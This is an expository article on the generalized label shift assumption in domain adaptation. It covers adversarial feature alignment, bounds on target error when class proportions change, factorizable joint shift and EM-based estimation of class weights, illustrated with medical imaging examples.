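# Generalized label shift in learned representations for domain adaptation

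## Domain adaptation and changing class proportions

Generalized label shift (GLS) is an assumption used in domain adaptation, the machine learning problem of applying a classifier trained on labeled data from one setting to unlabeled data from another. It allows the class proportions and the raw inputs to differ between the two settings, as long as some learned representation of the inputs has the same distribution within each class in both. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues proposed it in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) because a popular family of adaptation methods breaks down when class proportions change.

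### Labeled source, unlabeled target

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, describe a model trained on labeled data from a few hospitals and then used at a new one, where staff collect and process the data differently. The problem also arises outside medicine. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, mention a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews that must then classify book reviews.

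X denotes the input and Y its true class. The labeled training data come from the source domain, a distribution P, and people use the model on the target domain, a distribution Q. The learner receives pairs (x, y) from P and inputs x alone from Q. Researchers call this setting unsupervised domain adaptation, although only the target data lack labels. The model consists of a feature map g, which turns each input into a representation Z = g(X), usually a list of numbers inside a neural network, and a classifier h, which predicts the class from Z. The aim is a small target error, which is the probability under Q that h(g(X)) differs from Y.

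Target labels are often missing for practical reasons. In breast screening, for example, a biopsy confirms a cancer only some time after the software has analyzed the image (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023, *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*). Without target labels, nobody can measure the error on the target data, and nobody can guarantee anything about it unless P and Q have something in common. Wu and colleagues note that for any algorithm and any source data, there is some target distribution on which the algorithm does badly. Every method in this field therefore assumes that something stays the same between P and Q.

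### Covariate shift and label shift

Two classic assumptions come from the two ways of factoring a joint distribution:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y).

Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each class given the input stays the same, so Q(X, Y) = Q(X) P(Y|X). Under **label shift**, the class proportions change but the distribution of raw inputs within each class stays the same, so Q(X, Y) = Q(Y) P(X|Y).

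*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes a task that can illustrate covariate shift, in which doctors label images of pigmented skin lesions as benign, suspicious or malignant. If a model learns from these labels at a clinic with mostly young patients and is then used at a clinic with mostly old ones, the mix of images changes. But because doctors assign the label by looking at the image, a given image should still get the same label if both clinics read images by the same rules.

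*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates label shift with pneumonia. A model is trained in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of which show the disease. It flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% in January. The natural explanation is an outbreak, in which more people have pneumonia but the disease looks the same on an X-ray.

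The outbreak breaks the covariate shift assumption, and a short calculation shows by how much. Define the class weights w_y = Q(Y=y)/P(Y=y), the factor by which each class has become more or less common. If label shift holds, Bayes' rule gives

Q(Y=y | x) ∝ w_y P(Y=y | x).

If the true rate of pneumonia rose from 0.1% in August to 5% in January, the weight for pneumonia would be 50 and the weight for its absence about 0.95. An X-ray that indicated a 10% chance of pneumonia in August would indicate roughly an 85% chance in January. A model that keeps its August probabilities will miss sick people, so Lipton and colleagues suspect that when the model flags 5% of patients, the true rate is even higher.

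Whether covariate shift or label shift is more plausible depends on the causal direction between image and label. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. It could change a doctor's visual reading, so in that case the image causes the label and covariate shift is the natural starting point. Editing a photograph of a lesion would not change a biopsy result. The disease causes the lesion's appearance, so label shift is the better first guess. Under covariate shift, one reweights source examples by Q(x)/P(x), which is how much more common their inputs have become. Under label shift, one reweights them by the class weights w_y, with only one weight per class.

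### When a new scanner changes every image

Label shift on raw inputs is a demanding condition because it requires the images of each class to follow the same distribution in both domains, including their contrast, noise and resolution. A new scanner can change all three at once, in sick and healthy patients alike. If the scanner leaves any consistent trace, the old and new images of one class may not overlap at all. Tachet des Combes and colleagues make this point about models that learn from synthetic images and must work on photographs, where label shift fails because the two sets of inputs are disjoint. Assuming covariate shift instead does not help. A single rule might still classify both kinds of image correctly, but the ratio Q(x)/P(x) is useless when no source example resembles a target one.

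If label shift held between two mammography devices, any quantity computed from the images, including a cancer-detection program's score, would have the same distribution among cancers on both. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial program on 22,673 Swiss screening mammograms from three devices. Among cancers found by screening, the median score (out of 100) was 75 on a Siemens device and 74 on a GE device, but 28 on a Philips device. The groups are small, with 33 cancers on the Philips device, and consist of different women. But across all mammograms, the Philips scores were still about 10 points lower after adjustment for age, breast density and some other differences, so patient mix is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

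In the same data, the program flagged 23.5% of Siemens mammograms and 5.0% of Philips ones when it used one threshold for all devices. Radiologists reading without the program found cancer at similar rates on the two machines, 5.27 per thousand women on the Siemens and 5.73 on the Philips. Assuming label shift would therefore lead to the false conclusion that the women on the Philips machine had far less cancer.

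A model's recall rate can differ even between devices from the same manufacturer. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system on British mammograms and found that it recalled 10.9% of women on a newer Hologic device and 6.3% on an older one. Recall rates alone cannot distinguish a change in the images from a change in the patients. This ambiguity is general. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn that a change in image characteristics can affect a model's outputs much as a change in disease prevalence does, and that correcting for the wrong kind of shift can make the model worse.

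### Adversarial alignment

If the raw images differ, perhaps g can learn to discard whatever the scanner added and keep what bears on the disease. The best-known attempt is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) of Ganin and colleagues. It builds on a bound by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, in which the target error is roughly at most the sum of the source error, a distance between the two input distributions, and a remainder that is small only when some single classifier does well on both domains. The first two terms can be estimated without target labels. DANN tries to make both small, measuring the distance between the source and target distributions of Z, but does not try to reduce the remainder.

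It does so by adding a third network, the domain discriminator d, which learns to tell source representations from target ones. One round of training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of source inputs and a batch of target inputs, and pass both through g.
2. Give the source representations to h and compute the classification loss, L_class, from their true labels. The target inputs play no part in this step.
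3. Give all the representations to d. For each one, d outputs a probability that it came from the source. The domain loss, L_domain, is the average penalty for wrong or unsure answers on the source batch plus the same average on the target batch.
4. Update the three networks. The classifier h changes so as to lower L_class, the discriminator d so as to lower L_domain, and the feature map g so as to lower L_class − λ L_domain.

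The minus sign makes the method adversarial, because g is trained to improve h's predictions and worsen d's. The weight λ sets how much the second task counts. A "gradient reversal layer" between g and d passes representations forward unchanged and flips the sign of the training signal on the way back, so standard training software can handle all three networks together. After training, one discards d and applies g and then h to target inputs.

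The discriminator d receives a representation and, during training, a domain label. It never receives the class, even for source examples, where the class is known.

Why a discriminator at chance is good news follows from a result about generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a discriminator in a similar game. Let p(z) and q(z) be the densities of the representation in the source and the target. At each point z, the best discriminator picks the value D that maximizes p(z) log D + q(z) log(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives

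D*(z) = p(z) / (p(z) + q(z)).

Where source representations are three times as dense as target ones, the discriminator's best estimate of the probability that a representation came from the source is 0.75. The best estimate is 1/2 everywhere exactly when p and q are equal. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proved this in *Generative Adversarial Nets* and showed that the best discriminator's score equals a constant plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions. So if an ideal discriminator does no better than chance on the output of a feature map, that divergence is zero and the overall distribution of Z is the same in both domains. This match is called marginal alignment, and it doesn't take class into account.

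A real discriminator can also fail to tell domains apart because it is weak. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) notes that, in the extreme case, a discriminator that can only give the same answer to every input cannot distinguish any two distributions. Chance performance is informative only if the discriminator had the capacity and training to do better.

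Two distances between distributions come up repeatedly in this subject.

- The **total variation distance** is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It runs from 0 to 1, and an ideal discriminator that sees equal numbers from each domain is right with probability 1/2 plus half this distance.
- The **Jensen-Shannon divergence** compares each distribution with the half-and-half mixture of the two, by the average logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and takes the mean of the two results. It is 0 for identical distributions and, as the deep learning text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, log 2 (about 0.69) for distributions that do not overlap.

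Ganin and colleagues tested DANN on a toy problem where it works well. The source data form two interlocking crescents, one per class, with 150 points in each. The target data are a fresh, unlabeled sample of the same shape, rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary small network separates the source classes but misclassifies some of the target data. DANN, with the same number of hidden units, classifies both datasets correctly, and its target representations are spread evenly among the source ones. In this experiment, each class makes up half the data in both domains. When the proportions differ, matching the overall distributions can itself force errors.

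### A two-class example and the missing labels

A small example will serve for the arithmetic from here on. There are two classes. In the source each makes up 50% of the data, and in the target class 1 makes up 70% and class 2 makes up 30%. The class weights are therefore

w = (0.7/0.5, 0.3/0.5) = (1.4, 0.6).

The source has 500 examples of each of two classes, and the target has 700 of the first and 300 of the second. Weighting the source examples by 1.4 for the first class and 0.6 for the second reproduces the target's proportions. The total variation distance between the two sets of proportions is 0.2, and their Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.021, so the shift is moderate.

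What one would like to establish is class-conditional alignment: that Z has the same distribution in both domains within class 1, and again within class 2. The source side of the comparison is easy, because the labels are there. On the target side the learner sees only the blend

Q(Z) = 0.7 Q(Z | Y=1) + 0.3 Q(Z | Y=2),

and does not even know the 0.7 and the 0.3. Many different pairs of class distributions produce the same blend. Suppose Z can take just two values, a and b, and that in the source 80% of class 1 and 20% of class 2 land on a. The sensible classifier predicts class 1 at a and class 2 at b, and errs 20% of the time. If the target classes behave in the same way, the share of target examples at a is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and the target error is again 20%. But a target in which 60% of class 1 and two thirds of class 2 land on a also puts 0.42 + 0.20 = 0.62 of its examples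 there. The unlabeled data are identical in the two cases, down to the last decimal, and in the second the same classifier errs 48% of the time.

More unlabeled data would not help, since unlabeled samples of Z have the same distribution in both targets. Tachet des Combes and colleagues treat the missing labels as the main obstacle to using their theory, because without them training cannot align the class distributions directly. Wu and colleagues observe that validation on the target needs the same labels, so a finished model cannot be checked on held-out target examples in the usual way.

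## Why matching all features at once fails when class proportions change

In the shared example, marginal alignment conflicts with classifying the target correctly. Suppose DANN's training succeeds completely, so that Z has the same distribution in both domains and h makes no mistakes on the source. Half of the source examples belong to class 1, so h predicts class 1 for half of them. Its prediction depends only on Z, so it also predicts class 1 for half of the target examples. But out of 1,000 target examples, 700 belong to class 1 and only 500 get that prediction. So h misclassifies at least 200 of them, a target error of at least 20%.

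Wu, Kaushik and colleagues make the same argument with cats and dogs in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019). If dogs are half of the source and a quarter of the target, a perfect source classifier on perfectly aligned features reaches at most 75% accuracy on the target. They prove that with two classes, zero source error and exact alignment, the target error is at least the difference in class proportions between source and target. The error arises because g can match the distributions only by placing the surplus target examples of one class where source examples of the other class lie.

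The 20% error is a best case. The 500 target examples that h assigns to class 1 could include all 300 members of class 2, which would leave only 200 correct predictions and an error of 80%. Prediction counts alone can't narrow the range of 20% to 80%. Classes can be mixed up this way even when the proportions are equal.

A larger change in proportions makes the result worse. Suppose class 1 makes up 1/2 of the source and 9/10 of the target. With exact alignment and no source error, h still predicts class 1 for half of the target, so its accuracy there is between 40% and 60%. Always predicting class 1 would give 90% accuracy. If only the class proportions changed, a perfect source classifier trained without adaptation would stay perfect on the target. The inputs within each class have the same distribution in both domains, so all of the error in this case comes from alignment.

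A low overall error can also hide poor performance on a rare class. In the pneumonia outbreak described earlier, a classifier that was perfect in August would flag only 0.1% of patients in January if the features were perfectly aligned. If 5% of patients are sick by then, it would find at most one in 50 of them, but its overall error could be as low as 4.9%.

### A lower bound on the combined error

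Real systems reach neither perfect alignment nor zero source error, so a more general statement is useful. Write ε_P and ε_Q for the source and target errors, Ŷ = h(Z) for the prediction, and TV for the total variation distance. P_Y, P_Z and P_Ŷ are the source distributions of the true class, the representation and the prediction, and Q_Y, Q_Z and Q_Ŷ are the same for the target. Then

ε_P + ε_Q ≥ TV(P_Y, Q_Y) − TV(P_Z, Q_Z).

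Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this for two classes. Their subject is fairness, so their two distributions describe two groups of people, and the aim of alignment is to keep the representation from revealing who belongs to which group. The mathematics is the same for two domains, and the argument works for any number of classes:

1. The predictions can't differ between domains by more than the representations do. The event "h predicts class 1" is also an event about Z, namely that Z falls in the region where h predicts class 1. Since TV is the largest difference in probability over all events, TV(P_Ŷ, Q_Ŷ) ≤ TV(P_Z, Q_Z). This is a case of the data processing inequality, which holds that applying one function to samples from two distributions never makes the distributions easier to tell apart.
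2. Predicting the wrong proportions requires making errors. Take any set of classes. The share of examples whose true class is in the set can exceed the share whose prediction is in the set only if some examples have their true class inside it and their prediction outside. Each of those is an error, so TV(P_Y, P_Ŷ) ≤ ε_P and TV(Q_Y, Q_Ŷ) ≤ ε_Q.
3. TV obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from P_Y to Q_Y is at most the length of the detour through the two distributions of predictions:

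TV(P_Y, Q_Y) ≤ TV(P_Y, P_Ŷ) + TV(P_Ŷ, Q_Ŷ) + TV(Q_Ŷ, Q_Y) ≤ ε_P + TV(P_Z, Q_Z) + ε_Q.

Moving TV(P_Z, Q_Z) to the other side gives the bound.

In the shared example, TV(P_Y, Q_Y) is 0.2. Both errors can be zero only if TV(P_Z, Q_Z) is at least 0.2, which means that an ideal domain discriminator is right at least 60% of the time. A capable discriminator performing at chance, which earlier seemed a good sign, now suggests that the errors can't both be zero. Consider a representation that keeps the two classes fully apart and gives each class the same distribution in both domains. A discriminator that guesses "target" for class 1 and "source" for class 2 is right for 70% of target examples and 50% of source examples, or 60% on average. DANN's domain loss therefore pushes g away from this representation, even though it allows zero error in both domains.

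The bound also explains why the theory behind DANN did not predict this failure. The inequality of Ben-David and colleagues includes a remainder, the smallest combined error that any single classifier can reach. When the inequality is applied to Z, this remainder depends on g. In the example, exact alignment reduces the distance term to zero but raises the remainder to at least 0.2.

The result holds for every g and h, regardless of the training method or the amount of data. Zhao and colleagues note that using a separate feature map for each domain doesn't help either, because the proof relies only on the two distributions of Z and a shared classifier. The bound applies to the sum of the source and target errors and doesn't determine how the error is split between them. In practice, training on source labels keeps the source error low, so most of the error is on the target.

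Zhao and Gordon tested the tradeoff on census records by predicting whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. In their data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much, a gap of 0.197, which is almost the same as in the shared example. They trained a network against an adversary trained to predict a person's sex from the network's last hidden layer.

| | No adversary | Strongest adversary |
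|---|---|---|
| Gap between men and women in the share predicted to earn $50,000 or more | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Error for men plus error for women | 0.275 | 0.360 |
| Lower bound on that sum (0.197 minus the gap in predictions) | 0.008 | 0.169 |

The network had correct labels for both groups, so missing labels can't explain the rise in error. The bound doesn't explain all of it either, since the errors were far above the minimum in both cases. A strong adversary may also destroy useful information for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they ran DANN on digit images: target accuracy rose quickly and then slowly fell while source accuracy kept improving.

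### The Jensen-Shannon version

The best-known form of the result, which Zhao and colleagues proved for two classes, uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) instead of total variation:

ε_P + ε_Q ≥ ½ (√JS(P_Y, Q_Y) − √JS(P_Z, Q_Z))²,

as long as JS(P_Y, Q_Y) is at least as large as JS(P_Z, Q_Z). Tachet des Combes and colleagues extended it to any number of classes. Its appeal is that JS(P_Z, Q_Z) is the quantity DANN minimizes when its discriminator is ideal.

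The proof follows the same three steps. The data processing inequality holds for JS as well. The divergence between true and predicted proportions is at most their total variation distance, which is at most the error. The triangle inequality fails for JS itself but holds for its square root, so the combined statement is

√JS(P_Y, Q_Y) ≤ √ε_P + √JS(P_Z, Q_Z) + √ε_Q.

One then moves the middle term to the left, squares both sides, and uses (√a + √b)² ≤ 2(a + b).

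In the shared example, JS(P_Y, Q_Y) is about 0.021, so exact alignment gives a lower bound of about 1% on the combined error. (Zhao and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which make the divergence 0.030 and the bound 1.5%.) The elementary argument gave a lower bound of 20%. Both bounds are correct, but the Jensen-Shannon bound is almost 20 times weaker, for two reasons.

Most of the looseness in the bound comes from replacing the error with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the true proportions are 70/30 and the predicted ones are 50/50, at least 20% of the predictions are wrong, yet the divergence is only 0.021. For small gaps between the proportions, total variation grows in proportion to the gap and the Jensen-Shannon divergence grows with its square, so halving the gap halves the total variation bound and roughly quarters the Jensen-Shannon bound. The last step of the proof loosens the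 bound by another factor of two, because that step is exact only when the source and target errors are equal, and here the source error is zero.

Zhao and Gordon show that under exact alignment the total variation bound is always larger than the Jensen-Shannon bound. Someone who reads only the Jensen-Shannon version could wrongly conclude that a shift from 50/50 to 70/30 hardly matters. Neither bound covers every failure. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is not the tightest possible and give an example with equal class proportions in which it equals zero, although the source and target errors always add up to 1.

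### Discriminators that also receive the predicted class

A natural fix is to give the discriminator information about class. The true target classes are unknown, so the conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN) uses the classifier's predictions. For each input, it multiplies the representation Z by each of the class probabilities from h and passes all the products to the discriminator as one longer input, Z̃. If Z is (2, −1) and h assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the two classes, Z̃ consists of the blocks (1.8, −0.9) and (0.2, −0.1).

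Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the Jensen-Shannon bound also holds with Z̃ in place of Z. Only the data-processing step needs a new argument, which must show that the predictions differ between domains by no more than Z̃ does. In the appendix, they assume that h puts all its probability on one class. Every block of Z̃ except one is then zero, and the position of the nonzero block gives the prediction. They therefore treat Z → Z̃ → Ŷ as a Markov chain, meaning that once Z̃ is known, Z adds no information about Ŷ.

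In the public NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Tachet des Combes and colleagues, one reviewer called this chain incorrect because CDAN computes the prediction Ŷ from Z and uses Z̃ only for the discriminator, so Z̃ depends on Ŷ. Their response, which also appears in the appendix, gives the operation that picks out the nonzero block its own definition, separate from the classifier. After the rebuttal, the reviewer still considered the argument inaccurate because the classifier and the block selection are not independent of each other.

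The reviewer is right about the order of computation, but the theorem still holds. The data processing inequality requires only that one fixed function, the same in both domains, maps Z̃ to Ŷ, even if the software computed Ŷ first. According to the appendix, the bound holds for any discriminator input that determines the prediction.

The assumption about h is unnecessary. Class probabilities add up to 1, so adding the blocks of Z̃ gives Z. In the example, (1.8, −0.9) plus (0.2, −0.1) is (2, −1), and applying h to this sum gives the prediction. Z̃ therefore contains the same information as Z, and an ideal discriminator can separate the domains equally well with either. This makes exact alignment of Z̃ equivalent to marginal alignment, so the minimum target error for a perfect source classifier in the shared example is still 20%. A real discriminator has limited capacity and may separate the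 domains more easily with one input than the other, so CDAN can still behave differently from DANN in training.

### Why both kinds of alignment can't hold together

*When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (Luo and Ren, 2024) proves that no feature map can align both the overall distribution of Z and the distribution of each class if the class proportions differ and the class distributions of Z are linearly independent. Linear independence means that no class's distribution is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights. Equivalently, Σ_y t_y P(Z | Y=y) is zero everywhere only if every weight t_y is zero.

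The reason is short. Suppose each class has the same distribution of Z in both domains. The difference between the overall distributions is then

P(Z) − Q(Z) = Σ_y [P(Y=y) − Q(Y=y)] P(Z | Y=y).

Because the proportions differ, some of the weights in square brackets are not zero. Linear independence then means the sum can't be zero everywhere, so P(Z) and Q(Z) differ.

In the shared example, the difference is 0.2 × [P(Z | Y=2) − P(Z | Y=1)]. It is zero only if both classes have the same distribution of Z, in which case Z can't distinguish them. In the two-valued representation from the previous section, if each class keeps the same distribution of Z across domains, 50% of source examples and 62% of target examples are at a. An ideal discriminator would identify the domain correctly 56% of the time. A feature map could remove that difference only by changing the distribution of at least one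 class in at least one domain.

Luo and Ren consider linear independence a reasonable assumption because classes whose distributions coincide can't be told apart anyway. With two classes, linear independence only requires the distributions to differ, but with three or more it requires more than that. Suppose class 1 always lands on a, class 2 always lands on b, and class 3 lands on each half the time. If the proportions go from 40/40/20 in the source to 30/30/40 in the target, half of the examples are at a in both domains. Both kinds of alignment then hold even though all three class distributions are different. This exception is of little use, though, because class 3 can't be identified from Z. The best source classifier never predicts class 3 and errs on 20% of the source and 40% of the target.

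A useful representation generally cannot align the marginals exactly when class proportions change. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues propose a looser requirement, that the target density of Z be at most 1 + β times the source density at every point. In the shared example, a representation that separates the classes and aligns each of them has a target-to-source density ratio of 1.4 where class 1 lies and 0.6 where class 2 lies, so β = 0.4 is enough to allow it. Choosing β well requires some idea of how much the proportions have changed. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that other representations can meet the looser requirement and still predict badly on the target. GLS does not require the marginals to match, even approximately.

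## The generalized label shift assumption

A representation Z = g(X) satisfies GLS if

P(Z | Y=y) = Q(Z | Y=y) for every class y.

This definition, by Tachet des Combes and colleagues, applies the label shift assumption to the representation rather than the raw inputs. In the two-valued example, GLS requires that 80% of class 1 and 20% of class 2 map to the value a in the target, as they do in the source.

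Under this definition, GLS is a property that a trained network's feature map either has or lacks for a given pair of domains. The abstract of the same paper states the assumption as an existence claim, that some representation of the input is invariant given the label. That claim is about the two domains, and it can be true even if a particular trained network lacks the property. An adapted model may therefore fail because no useful invariant representation exists, or because one exists but training produced a different map. The existence claim is the reason to try the method at all, but the formal results about target error concern the property of the feature map.

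Unlabeled data can't confirm that GLS holds. The two targets described earlier, with errors of 20% and 48%, both have 62% of their examples at a, but GLS holds only in the first.

### Boundary cases

If g is the identity map, Z is the raw input and GLS is ordinary label shift. Whenever label shift holds, GLS also holds for every other feature map, because applying the same function to equal distributions gives equal distributions.

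If g maps every input to the same constant, GLS holds for any two domains. Taken literally, the claim that some g satisfies GLS is therefore always true. Wu and colleagues face the same problem with conditionally invariant components (CICs), which are features whose distribution given the label is the same in all source domains and in the target. They treat constants as a trivial case and assume that CICs useful for prediction exist.

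The most favorable case is a task without label noise, where a single function h* gives the true class of every input in both domains. If g = h*, then Z equals Y, so each class maps to its own value in both domains and GLS holds. Tachet des Combes and colleagues consider this compatibility with a perfect classifier arguably the most important property of GLS. Marginal alignment is not compatible with a perfect classifier when class proportions change.

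The existence of a perfect labeling function h* doesn't tell the learner how to label the target. Suppose the source images come from an old scanner, the target images come from a new one, and no image could have come from both. Suppose also that a second world has the same images, but with every target label swapped. A function that agrees with h* on the old scanner's images and contradicts it on the new scanner's images labels the second world perfectly and satisfies GLS there. The learner receives identical data in both worlds, so it can't tell which function is correct.

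If a representation Z satisfies GLS, so does any function of Z, including the predictions h(Z). But two features can each satisfy GLS while the pair does not. Suppose that within each class, each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability in both domains, but the two features are always equal in the source and always different in the target. Each feature satisfies GLS on its own, but the domain can be determined exactly from the pair. A network's representation usually has many features, so checking them one at a time is not enough.

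### Keeping the information about the class

The constant map shows that GLS needs a second condition. The strongest version is sufficiency: Z is sufficient for Y if the input adds nothing about the class once Z is known, so that

P(Y | X) = P(Y | Z) and Q(Y | X) = Q(Y | Z).

A perfect labeling function is sufficient. A constant is not, unless the inputs carry no information about the class in the first place.

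Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2016) also use a weaker condition in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*. They call a transformation trivial if the class distributions of the transformed features are linearly dependent, which for two classes means that they are identical. Excluding trivial transformations rules out constants but little else. For example, a representation that maps 51% of class 1 and 49% of class 2 to the value a is nontrivial but nearly useless. Their method therefore adds a penalty that grows when the original features carry information about the class that the extracted components lack.

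This penalty requires labels, so it can be computed on the source but not on an unlabeled target. A representation may well be sufficient in only one domain. If a new scanner shows small calcifications that the old one blurred, a feature map trained to classify the old images may discard these calcifications.

Sufficiency can also conflict with GLS. The overall color of a stained tissue slide might help identify a tumor in one laboratory but mean something else in another. GLS then requires g to drop the color, but sufficiency requires g to keep it. Both conditions hold only if the invariant features contain all the information about the class. A representation that satisfies GLS without being sufficient can still support a good classifier, but the classifier lacks whatever the discarded features would have added.

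### From GLS to factorizable joint shift

When Z does satisfy both conditions, something follows about the raw inputs. The relevant notion is factorizable joint shift (FJS), which comes from He, Yang and Wang (2022), in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift*. Two domains are related by FJS if the ratio of their joint densities is a function of the input times a function of the class:

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = u(x) v(y).

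Label shift is the case where u is constant, and covariate shift is the case where v is constant. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, shows that any FJS amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. Tasche also proves, for classes and for real-valued labels, that GLS with a sufficient representation implies FJS on the raw inputs. For classes the argument is short:

1. Split the density ratio into a factor for the input and a factor for the class given the input: q(x, y)/p(x, y) = [q(x)/p(x)] × [Q(Y=y | x)/P(Y=y | x)].
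2. Since Z is sufficient in both domains, replace x by z = g(x) in the second factor.
3. GLS is label shift on Z, so Bayes' rule gives Q(Y=y | z) = w_y P(Y=y | z) / Σ_k w_k P(Y=k | z), where the w_k are the class weights.
4. Divide by P(Y=y | z), then use sufficiency again to put x back in place of z in the sum.

The result is

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = w_y × [q(x)/p(x)] / Σ_k w_k P(Y=k | x).

The first factor depends only on the class and the rest depends only on the input.

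To illustrate this, suppose each image in the shared example has the value a or b and is also either bright or dark, where brightness is unrelated to class. Half of the source images are bright, compared with 90% of the target images. Label shift fails on the raw images because a larger share of each class is bright in the target. The value a or b satisfies GLS and is sufficient. The function u is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for bright images and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for dark ones, and v is 1.4 for class 1 and 0.6 for class 2. Bright images of class 1 are therefore 1.8 × 1.4 = 2.52 times as common in the target as in the source, whether their value is a or b.

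For any input x that can occur in the source, the target probabilities satisfy Q(Y=y | x) ∝ w_y P(Y=y | x). The feature map g no longer appears in this formula, which is the same as under ordinary label shift. Someone who knows the source probabilities P(Y | x) needs only the class weights w_y to classify the target optimally.

### Skipping the representation

This leads Tasche to suggest that it might make sense to stop looking for an invariant representation and estimate the class weights directly, with an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. For a finite number of classes, the algorithm is one that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002:

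1. Take the source proportions as a first guess at the target proportions, so that every weight is 1.
2. For each target input, multiply the source probability of each class by its current weight, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
3. Average these probabilities over all target inputs. The averages are the new guess, and dividing them by the source proportions gives the new weights.
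4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess barely changes.

In the shared example, the source probability of class 1 is 0.8 at a and 0.2 at b, and 62% of target inputs are at a. The first round raises the estimated share of class 1 from 50% to 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.2 = 57.2%. The second raises it to 61.7%, and further rounds approach the true 70%. The change in brightness makes no difference. Under GLS with a sufficient representation, u(x) averages exactly 1 over the source examples of each class, so the update leaves the true weights unchanged.

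That restriction on u is essential. Without it, one can choose u for any positive function v so that their product reproduces the observed target inputs exactly, and therefore one can't infer v from those inputs. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022), an earlier paper by Tasche, notes more generally that FJS does not determine the shift without target labels or further assumptions.

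Tasche's analysis assumes that every kind of labeled input in the target also occurs in the source, which Tasche calls a rather strong assumption. This assumption excludes the non-overlapping synthetic and real images that helped motivate GLS, because the source doesn't define P(Y | x) for inputs that never occur there. Even where the inputs overlap, the source probabilities must be well calibrated, and Tasche regards estimating them as the main challenge.

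Each round of the algorithm leaves the input distribution implied by the current weights at least as close to the observed one as it was before, in terms of the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another). But the weights may not converge, and the final fit may not be exact. For instance, if every source class has a bell-shaped feature distribution, no reweighting of N classes can reproduce a target with N + 1 peaks. An imperfect fit need not harm classification, because label shift and the restricted form of FJS give the same class probabilities if the target proportions are the same.

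With real-valued labels, the estimated label distribution can depend on the initial guess. Tasche ran the algorithm from three initial guesses on a feature with two possible values and a normally distributed label. All three runs matched the first value's target share of 40% to within about 0.01 percentage points, but they produced clearly different label distributions, and nothing in the data favored any one of them.

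Tasche expects sufficiency to hold at least approximately, because people who learn representations try not to lose predictive power. This is plausible for the source domain, where they can measure that loss, but less certain for the target domain. Tasche reports no experiment comparing the EM approach with learned representations. The suggestion is most attractive when the new domain changes how often familiar kinds of image appear. When the images themselves are new, one still needs something like g to relate them to the old ones.

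### Labels that cause features

The usual argument that a useful invariant representation should exist is causal. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf et al., 2012) distinguishes causal learning, which predicts an effect from its cause, from anticausal learning, which predicts a cause from its effects. Diagnosing a disease from an X-ray is anticausal. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) observes that many classifiers also predict causes from effects.

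The causal direction matters because the process that generates a cause is separate from the mechanism that turns it into an effect, as in the pneumonia outbreak. Gong and colleagues apply this idea to domain adaptation. If Y causes X, P(Y) and P(X|Y) can change independently, and the target inputs reflect both changes. If X causes Y, the distribution of inputs contains no information about P(Y|X), so unlabeled target data offer little help when P(Y|X) changes.

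A change of domain may also affect only some of the mechanisms by which the class produces features. Wu and colleagues model this as X = f(Y) + noise, where f may differ between domains, but the noise is independent of Y and has the same distribution in every domain. If a coordinate of f is the same in every domain, the corresponding feature has the same distribution within each class across domains and is therefore a CIC.

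A learned representation can be invariant even when no single raw feature is. Suppose a scanner adds the same amount to the brightness of a lesion and the tissue around it. Neither brightness satisfies GLS, but the difference between them can. Tachet des Combes and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits from two datasets, whose contours might look very similar if extracted suitably from each. They note that using separate feature maps for the source and the target can make GLS easier to achieve.

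The search for such features predates the name GLS. In 2013, Kun Zhang and colleagues studied "generalized target shift", where P(Y) and P(X|Y) both change. Their method assumed that shifting and rescaling could make every feature match across domains. Four years before GLS was named, Gong and colleagues considered this too restrictive, because many features are noisy or don't match even after such a correction. They instead looked for linear combinations of the features whose distribution given the class stays the same, while also estimating the target's class proportions. This is the GLS condition restricted to linear combinations.

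They doubted, however, that one could always find enough invariant components that also separate the classes well, so they defined conditional transferable components, whose location and scale within each class may differ between domains. For example, a feature might have mean 10 and standard deviation 2 among source examples of class 1, and mean 13 and standard deviation 3 in the target. Multiplying the source values by 1.5 and subtracting 2 corrects the difference. The method has to infer these corrections without target labels, so it includes a penalty that keeps them small.

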